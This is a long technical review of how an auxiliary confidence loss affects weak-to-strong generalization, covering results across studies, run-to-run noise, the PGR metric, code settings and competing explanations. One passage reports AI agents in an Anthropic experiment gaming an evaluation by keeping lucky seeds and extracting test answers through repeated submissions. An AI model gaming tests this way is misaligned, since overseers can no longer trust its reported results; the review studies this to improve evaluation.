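On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 categories, the loss helped most for the pair of models with the widest accuracy gap. It added 1.16 points for that pair, in which MobileNet-V2 scored 66.85% and a ResNet50 trained on true labels scored 80.43%. The pair with the narrowest gap, under 5 points, was the only one that did slightly worse with the loss. This fits OpenAI's finding that the loss helps most when the gap is wide.

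But these students seem to have started from random weights, so the loss can't have brought out abilities from pretraining, as it is meant to do in language models. The two students labeled ViT-B are a better comparison to language models because they had already learned from unlabeled images. They gained only 0.06 and 0.16 points.

The shifted datasets cover wildlife photographs (iWildCam), tissue slides (Camelyon17) and satellite images (FMoW). Standard deviations between runs were 1.4 to 2.7 points, so the changes of about 1 point are not reliable individually. The team also repeated the comparison twice with more varied supervisors. In both repeats, the loss helped on the tissue slides and hurt on the satellite images. On the wildlife photographs, it hurt in one repeat and helped in the other.

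Guo and colleagues also varied α from 0.1 to 0.9 on several pairs. Changing α affected the results more than changing the main setting of their own method did, a temperature that controls how sharp the probabilities are. Their method adjusts the weight for each image automatically, so they had an interest in showing that a fixed α is hard to choose. Still, the other teams' results may depend noticeably on α, which most of them don't report.

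### Has anyone repeated the widest gap?

No published study appears to have repeated the test at OpenAI's widest gap, which paired GPT-4 with a supervisor that had about a ten-millionth of its compute. The widest gap in the tables, measured by parameters, is between Qwen2.5-0.5B and Meditron-70B, a medical model 140 times as large. If compute grows with the square of the parameters, as EleutherAI assumed, Meditron-70B had about 20,000 times as much compute, a gap still 500 times smaller than OpenAI's. If both models saw similar amounts of text, it had only about 140 times as much.

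The loss had no effect on that pair, but this barely tests OpenAI's claim. The supervisor answered 25.7% of the questions correctly, about the same as guessing among four answers. Even the strong ceiling was only 36.4%, which suggests the student had little relevant ability to bring out.

The GPT-2 and Qwen-14B pair is more informative. If the supervisor was the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, the student was about 110 times as large. The accuracy gap was probably comparable to some of OpenAI's widest: GPT-2 scored 65% to 67% on the three datasets, and the ceilings were 90% to 93%. The loss raised PGR by 15 percentage points on SciQ and 6 on CosmosQA but lowered it by 15 on BoolQ, whereas OpenAI's median rose by about 55. This suggests that a wide accuracy gap is not enough for the loss to produce large gains.

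This suggests that OpenAI's gain does not appear in every case where the supervisor is much less accurate than the ceiling. It is weaker evidence against OpenAI's original result, because it covers only three datasets, and because Qwen-14B is much smaller than GPT-4 and seems to have been trained with an α of 0.5, while OpenAI used 0.75 for its largest students. The highest PGR in these papers for the loss with a single supervisor is 0.71, for OPT-1.3B and Qwen-7B on SciQ.

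Researchers could get much closer to OpenAI's widest gap without access to its models. By EleutherAI's rule, a 70-billion-parameter student would need a supervisor with about 22 million parameters, and public language models of roughly that size exist. Running such a pair on OpenAI's 22 datasets, with α at both 0.5 and 0.75, would test the original claim much more directly than any of the experiments above.

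## How much of the reported effect could be chance, tuning or the choice of metric?

With open models, the confidence loss mostly changes accuracy by a point or two, and changing only the random seed can move a student's score that much. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI acknowledged the problem in a note at the top of a released version of their code. They write that the code doesn't use exactly the paper's settings, but gives "qualitatively similar results when using large model size gaps and multiple seeds". A single run on two models of similar size may well give a different result.

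Chance could explain many of the small gains and losses that other teams report, but it is unlikely to explain OpenAI's largest gain. Tuning is a more serious concern for that result.

### The released code

The code comes with charts for SciQ, Amazon Polarity, BoolQ, CosmosQA and Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. Each chart plots the students' accuracy against the strong ceiling's for each supervisor and loss, and gives the median PGR for each loss. OpenAI published these results only as images, without scores for individual runs, so readers can't use them to check how often the confidence loss wins on a given seed.

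The corner table is also a coarse summary, because its median pools every pair with a student larger than its supervisor. The plotting code covers seven models, from GPT-2 to Qwen-14B, which makes 21 such pairs. Many have only a modest gap between student and supervisor, where OpenAI's own results give little reason to expect a benefit, so the median could barely move even if the loss helped a great deal when GPT-2 supervised Qwen-14B. For that pair, *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which used the code's default settings, found gains on SciQ and CosmosQA but a clear drop on BoolQ.

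The code departs from the paper in several ways:

| Setting | Paper | Released code |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum α | 0.75 for the largest students, 0.5 for the rest | 0.5 for all |
| Warm-up | steady rise over the first 20% of training | rise to 0.05 over the first 10%, then a jump to 0.5 |
| Share of each batch rounded up to 1 | half | the batch's average weak label |
| Early stopping | based on weak labels | none |
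| Class balance | researchers drop examples until the classes are equal | BoolQ left unbalanced |

The jump in the warm-up looks like a mistake. The code multiplies the maximum α by the fraction of training completed, but it would also have to divide by the length of the warm-up for the weight to rise smoothly. With a maximum of 0.5, the average weight over the first fifth of training is almost the same, about 0.26 in the code and 0.25 in the paper. But in the code, the student's own answers have almost no weight until it has seen about 2,000 examples, and then they suddenly make up half of the target. Teams that relied on this code probably tested the version with the jump.

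The change to the threshold should matter little on balanced data. If the weak labels in a batch average 0.6, the code rounds the top 60% of the student's predictions up to 1, much as the paper recommends for unbalanced data.

The lack of balancing may matter more. The answer to about 62% of BoolQ's validation questions is "yes", so a model that always answers "yes" scores about 62%. The student that did so badly in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* scored 62.22%. If that paper's experiments used the code's version of BoolQ, the student may have ended up answering "yes" to nearly everything, which is a different failure from trusting its own wrong answers about particular passages.

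### Variation from seed to seed

In the released code, the seed mostly controls the data. It determines which examples train the supervisor, which train the student, and in what order. On SciQ, it also determines whether each question appears with a right or a wrong answer, in both the training and test sets. The final layer always starts at zero, and the code turns off dropout, a common source of randomness in training. Two seeds therefore give somewhat different experiments. Comparing the losses on the same seed removes much of this variation, because both students are trained on the same weak labels and evaluated on the same test set.

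The studies that repeat their runs publish averages and sometimes standard deviations, but not the result for each seed. None of them, then, documents a case where the loss helped on one seed and hurt on another. The standard deviations still allow an estimate of how often this would happen. Cui and colleagues give them for the slot-filling task, with three seeds per method. The last column below assumes that the runs are independent and that scores follow a normal distribution:

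| Supervisor | Average change with the loss | Estimated chance that a single comparison has the opposite sign |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large | −0.014 | 20% |
| OPT-1.3B | +0.036 | 27% |
| Pythia-1.4B | −0.011 | 32% |
| BLOOM-1B1 | −0.006 | 42% |
| TinyLlama | −0.009 | 30% |

These percentages are rough because three runs give only a rough standard deviation. They suggest that someone who trained one student with each loss would get the "wrong" sign about three times in ten. The three-seed averages are also weak evidence, since none of the five changes is as large as two standard errors.

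Results on the shifted image datasets in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* are about as noisy. With standard deviations of 1.4 to 2.7 points, a change of about one point would reverse sign in 30% to 40% of single comparisons.

ImageNet is the exception, because its results vary little between runs. For AlexNet supervising the vision transformer without the confidence loss, Burns and colleagues reported 66.6% accuracy, and the two later teams got 66.68% and 66.83%. OpenAI's code trains only a linear classifier on fixed image features, using 40,000 images, so chance has little effect. A gain of 1.4 points is much larger than the differences between these results, so repeating the experiment would almost never reverse it.

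*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* measures run-to-run variation by splitting the students' error into bias, the error of the average prediction over all runs, and variance, the scatter of single runs around that average. For each combination of models, the researchers trained 20 supervisor-student pairs on Amazon Polarity, using five separate subsets of the data and four seeds. Bias was much larger than variance, so a student would make most of its mistakes on nearly every run. But the confidence loss changed accuracy on this dataset by only 0.3 to 0.6 points, a difference that even a small variance can hide.

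The loss may itself add noise. In *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, Yao and colleagues say they chose a low α partly to limit the randomness that the loss introduces within small batches. Cui and colleagues' results support this only weakly. Scores varied more with the loss than without it for three of the five supervisors, equally for one, and much less for the fifth, OPT-1.3B.

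### How many runs would be enough?

A standard formula gives the number of runs needed per method to detect a true difference δ when single runs have a standard deviation σ:

n ≈ 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · (σ / δ)² ≈ 15.7 · (σ / δ)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With a standard deviation of 2 accuracy points, which is realistic given the slot-filling results, the formula gives:

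- about 4 runs per method for a 4-point gain
- about 63 runs per method for a 1-point gain.

The first figure is slightly too low, because researchers also have to estimate the standard deviation from those few runs. A t-test, which accounts for this, needs about six runs.

Using the same seeds for both losses reduces the number of runs needed. If the two scores for a seed have a correlation of 0.5, 32 seeds are enough to detect the 1-point gain, with one run of each loss per seed. Several of these studies used only three seeds. With three independent runs per method and a standard deviation of 2 points, a study can reliably detect only differences of about 4.6 points or more. Few of the changes reported for open language models are that large, so if any one of these studies finds no clear effect, that is weak evidence that there is none.

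OpenAI's best result is much larger. Across a 30-point gap, it would amount to 16.5 points of accuracy, more than eight times the standard deviation assumed here. Ordinary variation between runs would hardly ever produce a gain that large on one dataset, let alone in the median of 22 datasets.

A small test set also adds noise. The original script in the Burns and colleagues release tests on 200 examples by default, which gives a standard error of 2.8 points at 80% accuracy. The later script is set to use 10,000 examples, which reduces the error to 0.4 points, but SciQ's test set has only 1,000, so the error there is larger. Both scripts print a margin of error beside the accuracy. It understates the full uncertainty because it covers only the choice of test examples and not the variation between training runs.

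### How PGR magnifies noise

PGR divides by the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the ceiling's, so it magnifies noise when that gap is small. A run-to-run standard deviation of 2 accuracy points becomes about 7 points of PGR if the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling 90%, but 100 points if they score 80% and 82%.

The supervisor's and ceiling's scores are also noisy. When all three scores come from single runs with the same independent noise, the standard deviation of PGR is approximately:

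(σ / gap) · √(1 + PGR² + (1 − PGR)²)

The square root lies between 1.22 and 1.41 for any PGR from 0 to 1, so the extra noise is moderate when the gap is wide. When the gap is narrow, the formula breaks down. With a true gap of 2 points and a standard deviation of 2, the supervisor would outscore the ceiling in about a quarter of experiments. The plotting code that Burns and colleagues released leaves pairs in which this happens out of its median PGR. This avoids meaningless ratios, but chance then partly determines which of the closest pairs count. The code reduces this problem by first averaging the supervisor's and ceiling's scores over all seeds.

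Comparing the PGRs of two losses is safer than interpreting either PGR alone. Both students share the same supervisor and ceiling, so errors in the supervisor and ceiling scores change the size of the difference but not its sign, as long as the measured gap between those scores stays positive. The size can still be misleading. The gain on ImageNet, which is the best established outside OpenAI, is only about 8 points of PGR because the gap there is 17.4 accuracy points. With a 2-point gap, a change of just 0.2 accuracy points would be 10 points of PGR.

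### What a median can hide

A median resists the absurd ratios that narrow gaps produce, but it can also ignore severe failures. Take five invented datasets:

| Dataset | PGR, naive finetuning | PGR, confidence loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 80% |
| B | 15% | 82% |
| C | 25% | 84% |
| D | 85% | 30% |
| E | 90% | −20% |

The median rises from 25% to 80%, the same as OpenAI's headline figures, even though the loss does serious damage on two of the five datasets and the average rises by only 7 points. OpenAI's real results are probably much better than this, given what the team reports about averages and individual datasets, but the medians alone would be consistent with both.

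A median over 22 datasets is also an uncertain estimate for tasks in general. If the datasets were a random sample of similar tasks, a 95% confidence interval for the median would run from the 7th-lowest result to the 16th-lowest. That interval can be wide when results differ as much between datasets as they do here, and narrowing it much would require more datasets rather than extra seeds.

### Accuracy or ranking?

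The choice between accuracy and the area under the ROC curve (AUC) could also affect the result. Accuracy depends on whether the student's probabilities fall above or below 0.5, while AUC depends only on their order. A student that gave every correct answer a probability of 0.9 and every wrong answer 0.6 would have an AUC of 1 but an accuracy of 50% on balanced data, because it would classify every answer as correct.

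The confidence loss could fix that fault without teaching the student anything about individual examples, because rounding half of each batch down to 0 pushes the lower predictions below 0.5. Accuracy would then rise while AUC stayed the same. OpenAI measured accuracy and EleutherAI measured AUC, so such a gain would appear only in OpenAI's results. This effect is unlikely to explain most of the difference between the two teams' results, since OpenAI found that the balancing step usually mattered little. Reporting both measures for the same students would show how much it contributes.

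### Settings that can create or erase the effect

**Weight and warm-up.** The maximum weight α and the length of the warm-up together determine how much the student learns from its own answers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* tried maximum weights of 0.5 and 0.75, each with a warm-up over the first 20%, 50% or 100% of training. All six settings are called the "confidence loss", but their average weight over a run ranges from 0.25 to about 0.68. OpenAI's main result used a higher α for the largest students, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from their size.

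**Batch size.** Rounding exactly half of each batch up to 1 causes more errors in smaller batches. Even a student that ranks every example correctly would have an average error rate of about 7% in a batch of 32, 14% in a batch of 8 and 19% in a batch of 4. The released code's threshold should cause fewer of these errors when the weak labels are good, because it follows the mix of labels in each batch.

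People who run large models on limited hardware often process a batch in small pieces, which can lead to a worse mistake. If they applied the code's threshold to one example at a time, the threshold would equal the student's own prediction, and the hardened answer would always be "no". OpenAI's code avoids this by collecting the predictions for the full batch before it computes the loss.

In a code comment, OpenAI's programmers describe the default learning rates as "not particularly tuned" and say they work reasonably well at a batch size of 32. With any other batch size, the script stops unless the user supplies a learning rate. A team that changes both the batch size and the learning rate may be measuring how the learning rate affects each loss as much as the difference between the losses.

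Training for too long hurts performance more with naive finetuning than with the confidence loss. On the language tasks, OpenAI's team compared stopping based on weak labels with stopping at the step with the highest true accuracy. When the gap between models was large, stopping at the most accurate step raised PGR by about 15 percentage points for naive finetuning but only about 5 for the confidence loss. Stopping there would therefore have reduced the confidence loss's advantage by about 10 points, leaving most of the 55-point gain at the widest gap.

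The gains in other studies are much smaller, so the stopping rule could determine whether the confidence loss appears to help. Training both students to the end favors the confidence loss. Using true labels to choose when to stop removes most of that advantage, but it also uses information that the experiment is supposed to withhold.

### Picking the best run

Reporting the best of several results inflates the score even when every setting is equally good. If six settings have the same true accuracy and independent noise, the best of them will score, on average, 1.27 standard deviations above that accuracy. If a single run has a standard deviation of 2 points and researchers average three seeds per setting, the best of six settings would look about 1.5 points better than it is.

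*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* reports only the best of six settings for the confidence loss. For the two hybrid losses it recommends, it reports the best of four settings and the best of five, while naive finetuning had none to choose from. The researchers describe separate data for training the supervisor, training the student and testing, but none for choosing between settings, so they may have chosen by test accuracy. Real noise on these datasets may be smaller than in the example, and the six settings share data, which reduces the inflation from picking the best one. Even so, selection alone could produce gains as large as those reported for the confidence loss on Amazon Polarity.

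Anthropic's experiment with AI agents is an extreme case because Wen and colleagues allowed unlimited submissions, which in effect turned the test set into a tuning set. In the worst example, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the one with the highest score, used it to train the next generation of models, and repeated this. If the scores of equally good runs had a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 16 runs would on average score 3.5 points too high, and the best of 100 would score 5 points too high. If the gap between the weak supervisor and the strong ceiling were 10 points, those errors would add 35 and 50 points to PGR.

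Some agents went further and extracted the true answers. They picked the five test examples they were least sure of, submitted both possible answers for each while leaving everything else unchanged, and kept whichever gave the higher PGR. The team found that only a very strict limit on submissions, around 10 over hundreds of hours of work, suppressed this behavior. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions but still did the same things.

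A lucky seed can also produce a model that really is better, but checking this requires new data because the test set was already used to choose the model. Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods the agents had found on chat preferences to math and coding problems, allowing changes to the settings but not to the methods. One worked on both, and the other worked on math but failed on coding. The confidence loss could be tested in a similar way, by fixing α, the warm-up and the stopping rule on one group of datasets and then reporting every seed on another.

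## Why would the same loss help in one setting and hurt in another?

The most likely explanation is that the confidence loss helps when the student is usually right on the examples where it disagrees with its supervisor, and hurts when it is usually wrong on them. The gradient calculation for a single example showed that the loss strengthens the student's current answer whether or not that answer is correct. OpenAI's measurements mostly fit this explanation, though other explanations fit some of them too.

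### Counting the disagreements

On a yes/no task, when student and supervisor give different answers, exactly one of them is right. Let d be the share of test examples on which they disagree, and q the share of those disagreements on which the student is right. Examples on which they agree add equally to both scores, so only the disagreements matter:

student accuracy − supervisor accuracy = dq − d(1 − q) = d(2q − 1)

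The student beats its supervisor if q, the share of their disagreements on which the student is right, is above 0.5. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75%, and they disagree on 35% of examples. Then in every 100 examples, the student is right on 25 of the 35 disagreements and wrong on 10, so q is about 0.71. If the supervisor instead scores 78%, the student 79%, and they disagree on 15%, the student is right on 8 disagreements and wrong on 7, so q is about 0.53. Strengthening the student's side of a disagreement therefore favors the correct answer most of the time in the first case, but only slightly more than half the time in the second.

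The loss changes accuracy by adding disagreements between the student and its supervisor, and the student may be right less often in these than in the existing ones. Suppose the loss makes the first student disagree with its supervisor on another 10 examples in every 100, and the student is right on only 4 of them. Accuracy falls by 2 points, even though the student is still right on 29 of its 45 disagreements. This could easily happen, because the disagreements that remain after naive finetuning are probably the ones where the student's own knowledge is clearest.

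The same arithmetic suggests why the loss does so much less when the capability gap is small. Take a student that is right 90% of the time and makes its mistakes independently of its supervisor's. With a supervisor at 60%, the two disagree on 42% of examples and the student is right on 86% of those. With a supervisor at 85%, they disagree on 22% and the student is right on only 61%. (Real models tend to miss the same hard questions. For the same two accuracies, that means fewer disagreements, with the student right on more of them.)

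The identity holds for any two models on any yes/no task, so it can't show what caused a gain. It also describes the finished student, while the loss acts on the student's answers during training, when those answers may be much worse.

q can also vary widely between kinds of example, which its average doesn't show. Suppose a student disagrees with its supervisor on 20% of examples, half of them about chemistry and half about law, and is right on 90% of the chemistry disagreements and 40% of the legal ones. Overall q is 0.65 and the student leads by 6 points across the whole test, gaining 8 on chemistry and losing 2 on law. A loss that strengthens all of these answers would also reinforce the legal mistakes. The identity also applies only to yes/no tasks, because on other tasks, such as chess puzzles, the two models can disagree and both be wrong.

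### Did the loss reduce the copying of mistakes?

Burns and colleagues measured how often students agreed with their supervisors. After naive finetuning, agreement was consistently high and often well above the supervisor's own accuracy. Agreement can exceed the supervisor's accuracy only if the student has copied some of its mistakes. If the supervisor is right on 60% of examples and the student agrees with it on 75%, both models make the same mistake on at least 15% of all examples.

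The confidence loss significantly lowered the student's agreement with its supervisor on the language tasks, mainly on examples where the supervisor was wrong. This is the most direct evidence for the explanation, because a student that stops copying a wrong yes/no answer must give the right one.

The effect also depends on how often the supervisor is wrong, because an accurate supervisor leaves few mistakes to correct. For example, the loss might lower the student's agreement with the supervisor by 10 percentage points on the supervisor's mistakes and by 2 points on its correct answers. If the supervisor were 60% accurate, the student would gain 4 points of accuracy from the mistakes and lose 1.2 on the correct answers. If the supervisor were 85% accurate, the student would gain 1.5 points and lose 1.7. The loss would be equally selective in both cases, but it would help the first student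 and slightly hurt the second.

In a few of the most successful settings, the student matched the ground truth more often than it matched the labels it had trained on. This is partly a consequence of the large gains and not fully separate evidence, since a student can only far outperform its supervisor by disagreeing with it often.

Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes even under naive finetuning. This is surprising, because they had more capacity to imitate and the training rewarded imitation. Their lower rate of copying would help explain why the loss worked best for large students, which had more correct disagreements with their supervisors for the loss to preserve.

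Disagreement with the supervisor isn't enough for the loss to help, though. On chess and reward modeling, larger students also agreed less with their supervisors, yet naive finetuning did poorly when the gap between supervisor and student was wide. With invented accuracies of 65% for a reward modeling supervisor and 75% for the ceiling, a PGR of 10% would put the student at 66%. If it disagreed with its supervisor on 15% of comparisons, it would be right on only about 53% of those. A student could therefore disagree often and gain almost nothing, and strengthening its disagreements with a confidence loss would do little good.

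#### Overfitting to the weak labels

On the language tasks, as on reward modeling, students often improved early in training and then got worse. The confidence loss reduced this late decline. But when the gap between supervisor and student was widest, a naively finetuned student was well behind one trained with the loss, even at its best point in training, so the loss seems to have also led students to a better solution.

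Oh, Song and Yun (2025) found a similar rise and fall without the confidence loss. Their theoretical study, *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analyzed a small nonlinear image network that learns from a linear one. With plentiful data, the student beat its supervisor early in training and then deteriorated. When data were scarce, but not too scarce, the student could fit the weak labels completely and still generalize well. Oh, Song and Yun suggest analyzing the confidence loss in future work.

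### The kind of mistake matters

Two supervisors with the same accuracy can produce very different students. Burns and colleagues showed this in a simplified experiment on SciQ, training only linear classifiers on the fixed internal features of a GPT-4-family model. They gave each supervisor a subset of the features and the student all of them, so the student could reproduce its supervisor exactly. They trained the supervisors on 10,000 examples with true labels and the students on another 13,000 with hard labels.

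The students barely improved on their supervisors. When the team instead used true labels, with enough flipped at random to match the supervisors' accuracy, the students did far better than their labels. Random mistakes have no pattern to learn, so with enough data they largely cancel out.

A third version combined the two kinds of mistake by adding random noise to the labels of a supervisor with 300 features. The student was about as accurate as the original supervisor, which means it removed the noise but kept the supervisor's systematic mistakes. These tests all used ordinary training, but they show which mistakes a confidence loss would have to prevent.

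The team then made several sets of artificial labels for each of a number of language datasets, all with the same error rate as a real supervisor. They flipped the true labels of:

- random examples
- the longest examples
- the shortest examples
- the examples on which the strong ceiling was least confident
- the examples on which the strong ceiling was most confidently correct.

Generalization varied "wildly" with the kind of mistake in the labels. Students overfitted much faster when the longest examples had the wrong labels than when the mistakes came from a real supervisor. When the mistakes were random, students often kept improving throughout training.

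Under the explanation based on disagreements, the loss should help much more with one of the two sets that use the ceiling's confidence than with the other, even though their labels are equally accurate. If the wrong labels fall where the student's model is most sure of the truth, its own answers there should usually be right, and strengthening them should help a great deal. If they fall where it is least sure, its answers are little better than guesses, and the loss should do much less.

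Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give a mathematical version of this point for linear students that minimize squared error. In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in each of two worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The student does better when it can't represent the supervisors' largest mistakes, because it then can't copy them.

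#### When copying is easy

A student can also learn to copy the supervisor before the loss takes effect. This probably happened when OpenAI's team wrote the supervisor's verdict into each question and average PGR fell almost to zero, even with the loss. The loss can only preserve disagreements that already exist. Once a student repeats the verdict, its hardened prediction matches the supervisor's answer, so both parts of the loss push it toward that answer.

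The warm-up may make this worse. The confidence weight starts at 0, and repeating a word from the prompt is easy to learn, so the student may already be copying by the time the weight is high. If so, a shorter warm-up should help in this experiment, but it could also reinforce early answers that have little to do with the task.

### Unbalanced classes and groups

A confident student can also go wrong by giving nearly every example the same answer. This may be why OpenAI's two simpler confidence terms did poorly on highly unbalanced classes. Both terms reward the student for moving its probability p away from 0.5, one through the squared distance (p − 0.5)² and the other by penalizing entropy, a measure of uncertainty. They also did poorly when the team left out the rebalancing procedure.

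Suppose only 10% of examples are positive and the student gives most of them a probability of 0.4, which is higher than it gives the negatives. It ranks the examples well, but a loss term that pushes every probability away from 0.5 moves the positives toward 0, and the student could eventually answer "no" to everything.

Accuracy can hide this failure. If 10 of 100 examples are positive, and the supervisor finds 8 of them but also raises 13 false alarms, its accuracy is 85%. A student that always answers "no" scores 90%. It disagrees with the supervisor on 21 examples and is right on 13 of them, so q is 0.62 and the student appears to have improved, even though it detects none of the positives.

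The main confidence loss guards against this by rounding half of each batch up to 1, but that share has to match the share of positives in the data. With 10% positives, even a perfect ranking would leave 40% of the examples with a wrong hardened answer. If the supervisor correctly gives one of these a probability of 0.1, a confidence weight of 0.5 produces a target of 0.55, which turns a correct "no" into a weak "yes".

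But balance can't explain most of the pattern, because OpenAI had already balanced its language datasets and the balancing step in the main loss usually made little difference. It may matter more in isolated cases, such as the poor BoolQ result with GPT-2 as the supervisor.

Even when classes are the same size, the groups within them may not be. In a set of animal photographs, most cows might stand in pastures and most camels in deserts, so a weak model could learn to tell them apart by the background. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied what happens when the share of untypical examples, such as cows in deserts, differs between the supervisor's training data and the data it labels. In their mathematical model, the student always beats its supervisor if the two shares are equal and there are enough weak labels. If the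 shares differ, the student can fail to beat its supervisor even with unlimited weak labels.

Their remedy also uses the student's confidence. After ordinary weak-to-strong training, they retrain the student on the examples where it is most confident, with a loss designed for noisy labels. This consistently beat naive finetuning across ten pairs of models when the two shares were far apart. A student's confidence can therefore be useful even when its supervisor has learned a misleading shortcut. However, this method uses confidence to choose examples for retraining, while the auxiliary confidence loss uses it to change the targets during training.

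### Other explanations

#### The student already knew the task

The loss may work on language tasks because the student's pretraining data included similar ones. Later teams found their most consistent gains on SciQ, which fits this explanation well because SciQ's questions probably resemble some in that data.

The image results fit this explanation less well. The vision transformer that gained from the loss on ImageNet had never been shown the categories it was to predict. The loss can therefore help even when the student's earlier training included no examples of people doing the task, though that gain was far smaller than OpenAI's best result on language.

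Familiarity can also be part of the explanation based on disagreements, since it is one reason a student's answers might be good. It matters mainly because it could limit how far the results extend. If students are usually right only because people have already written about these tasks, the loss may fail on problems that no person can solve.

#### The labels differed in form

OpenAI used hard labels for chess and soft labels for the language tasks, and the loss is difficult to apply to written answers. Together, these could account for much of the contrast between chess and the language tasks. They can't explain why naive finetuning did so poorly on reward modeling, which, like the language tasks, had two possible answers and soft labels.

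Low-confidence labels are a stronger rival explanation. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* moved labels toward 0.5 without changing which answer they favored. In the most extreme case, a label of 0.9 became 0.5004. Accuracy dropped rapidly with ordinary cross-entropy but stayed high with reverse cross-entropy, which makes the student confident in whichever answer the supervisor favors.

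So labels with low confidence can hurt a student even when they favor the correct answer. The confidence loss may have done no more than counteract this on HH-RLHF, but that is a poor explanation of OpenAI's largest gains, because the students in those experiments copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes.

#### Ordinary training had already brought out what the student knew

EleutherAI favors this explanation for its own weak results. It compares weak-to-strong training to Bayesian inference, where a conclusion depends on both the evidence and a prior, or initial expectation. The weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's imperfect rules than for the truth, but pretraining gives the student a stronger prior on the truth. A method that makes the student rely more on its prior should help, unless ordinary training already makes full use of that prior.

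EleutherAI also tried relying on the prior more directly. The team trained two kinds of probes (simple classifiers) to predict the weak labels from the student model's internal activity before finetuning, then used the probes' predictions either as answers or as new labels for training the student. Both approaches did poorly on many datasets, though they occasionally beat the ordinary student. Relying more on whatever is prominent in the model is evidently not enough, because the most prominent pattern may not be the one the task requires.

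Results from OpenAI's models are some evidence against this reading. On a subset of the language datasets, a linear probe trained on true labels averaged 72% accuracy on the original model, while finetuning on true labels reached 82%. When the team first finetuned the model on weak labels and then trained a probe on true ones, the probe reached 78%, well above the accuracy of the naively finetuned student's own answers.

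The naive student therefore contained information about the right answers that its outputs didn't reflect. The true labels in the last step can't fully explain this, because the same kind of probe did 6 points worse on the original model. But weak labels alone may still not be enough to bring that information out. EleutherAI could also be right about an 8-billion-parameter student but wrong about GPT-4.

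#### Experiments that could separate them

Researchers could test these explanations with open models:

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The student is usually right when it disagrees | Measure q after naive finetuning on many datasets, then train again with the loss | The loss helps most where q and d are high, and hurts where q is below 0.5 |
| The task was familiar from pretraining | Compare old tasks with ones written after pretraining, matched for supervisor and ceiling accuracy | The loss helps less on the new tasks |
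| The labels were too timid | Make the weak labels more confident without using the student's answers | This brings the same gain as the loss |
| Naive finetuning already brought out what the student knew | Try several confidence weights, and prompts with weakly labeled examples | None of them beats naive finetuning |

A cleaner test would compare familiar and new tasks with similar values of q. If the loss helped equally on both, familiarity would matter only because it improves the student's answers. If the loss still helped less on new tasks, the explanation based on disagreements would be incomplete. The first experiment also has a weakness, because q after naive finetuning describes only the disagreements that already exist, and the loss may add worse ones.

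### What theory predicts about confidence

Several theoretical results relate a student's gain to how far its predictions are from its supervisor's, a quantity called misfit. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends this relation from numerical prediction to classification. Under the paper's assumptions, the student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit, plus a small remainder.

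This resembles the identity for disagreements but is much more optimistic. If it also held for accuracy, the student would gain a full point for every point of disagreement, which requires q to be 1. The guarantee depends on strong conditions, including that the student's class of possible models contains the correct one and that training finds nearly the closest match to the supervisor within that class.

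*Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* drops several of these conditions and applies its result to the confidence loss directly. For cross-entropy, its inequality is:

student error ≤ supervisor error − KL(student, supervisor) + ε

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures misfit here, and ε is a remainder. The researchers split the KL term into two parts, one of which is the student's entropy. Lower entropy makes the bound on the student's error smaller, so they conclude that confident predictions help the student beat its supervisor. They cite OpenAI's loss as a method that encourages such predictions.

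The conclusion holds only if the remainder ε doesn't grow as the student becomes more confident. The remainder is small when the student's predictions match an average over the supervisors that could have produced that student. Pushing those predictions toward 0 or 1 may move them away from that average. The inequality alone also doesn't account for why the loss hurts on some datasets, because lower entropy looks helpful on every dataset if the other terms stay fixed.

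An exact formula in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* makes the risk easier to see. When the true answer is certain, the student's advantage in cross-entropy on one example is:

log(student's probability for the true answer / supervisor's probability for the true answer)

Suppose a supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and a student gives it 0.8. If the answer is "yes", the student's advantage is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If it is "no", the student's disadvantage is about 1.25, so the student has to be right on about 56% of such examples to break even. If the loss raises the student's probability to 0.95, the possible advantage grows only to 1.15, but the possible disadvantage grows to 2.64, and the student has to be right about 70% of the time.

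The break-even point for accuracy stays at 50% however confident the student is. The loss can therefore improve accuracy while making the probabilities worse, if the student isn't right often enough to justify the lower entropy. This would matter to anyone who uses those probabilities to decide when to trust the model.

#### Can a developer tell in advance?

Without true labels, a developer can measure how often two models disagree but can't tell which one is right. Li and Cai prove a related limit for their linear students. They construct two worlds with identical inputs, supervisor predictions and trained students, but one student does better than its supervisor in one world and worse in the other. No amount of unlabeled data can distinguish the two worlds. The proof doesn't cover the confidence loss, whose targets depend on the student's rounded answers, but the basic obstacle is the same.

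A small number of trustworthy labels could resolve the clearest cases. In a standard calculation with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, about 40 labeled disagreements are enough to distinguish a q of 0.71 from a coin toss. The second example's q of 0.53 would require nearly 1,800. Those labels would show whether the student's existing disagreements are good. To find out whether the loss adds good ones, the developer would have to train a second student with the loss and check the examples on which the two students differ.
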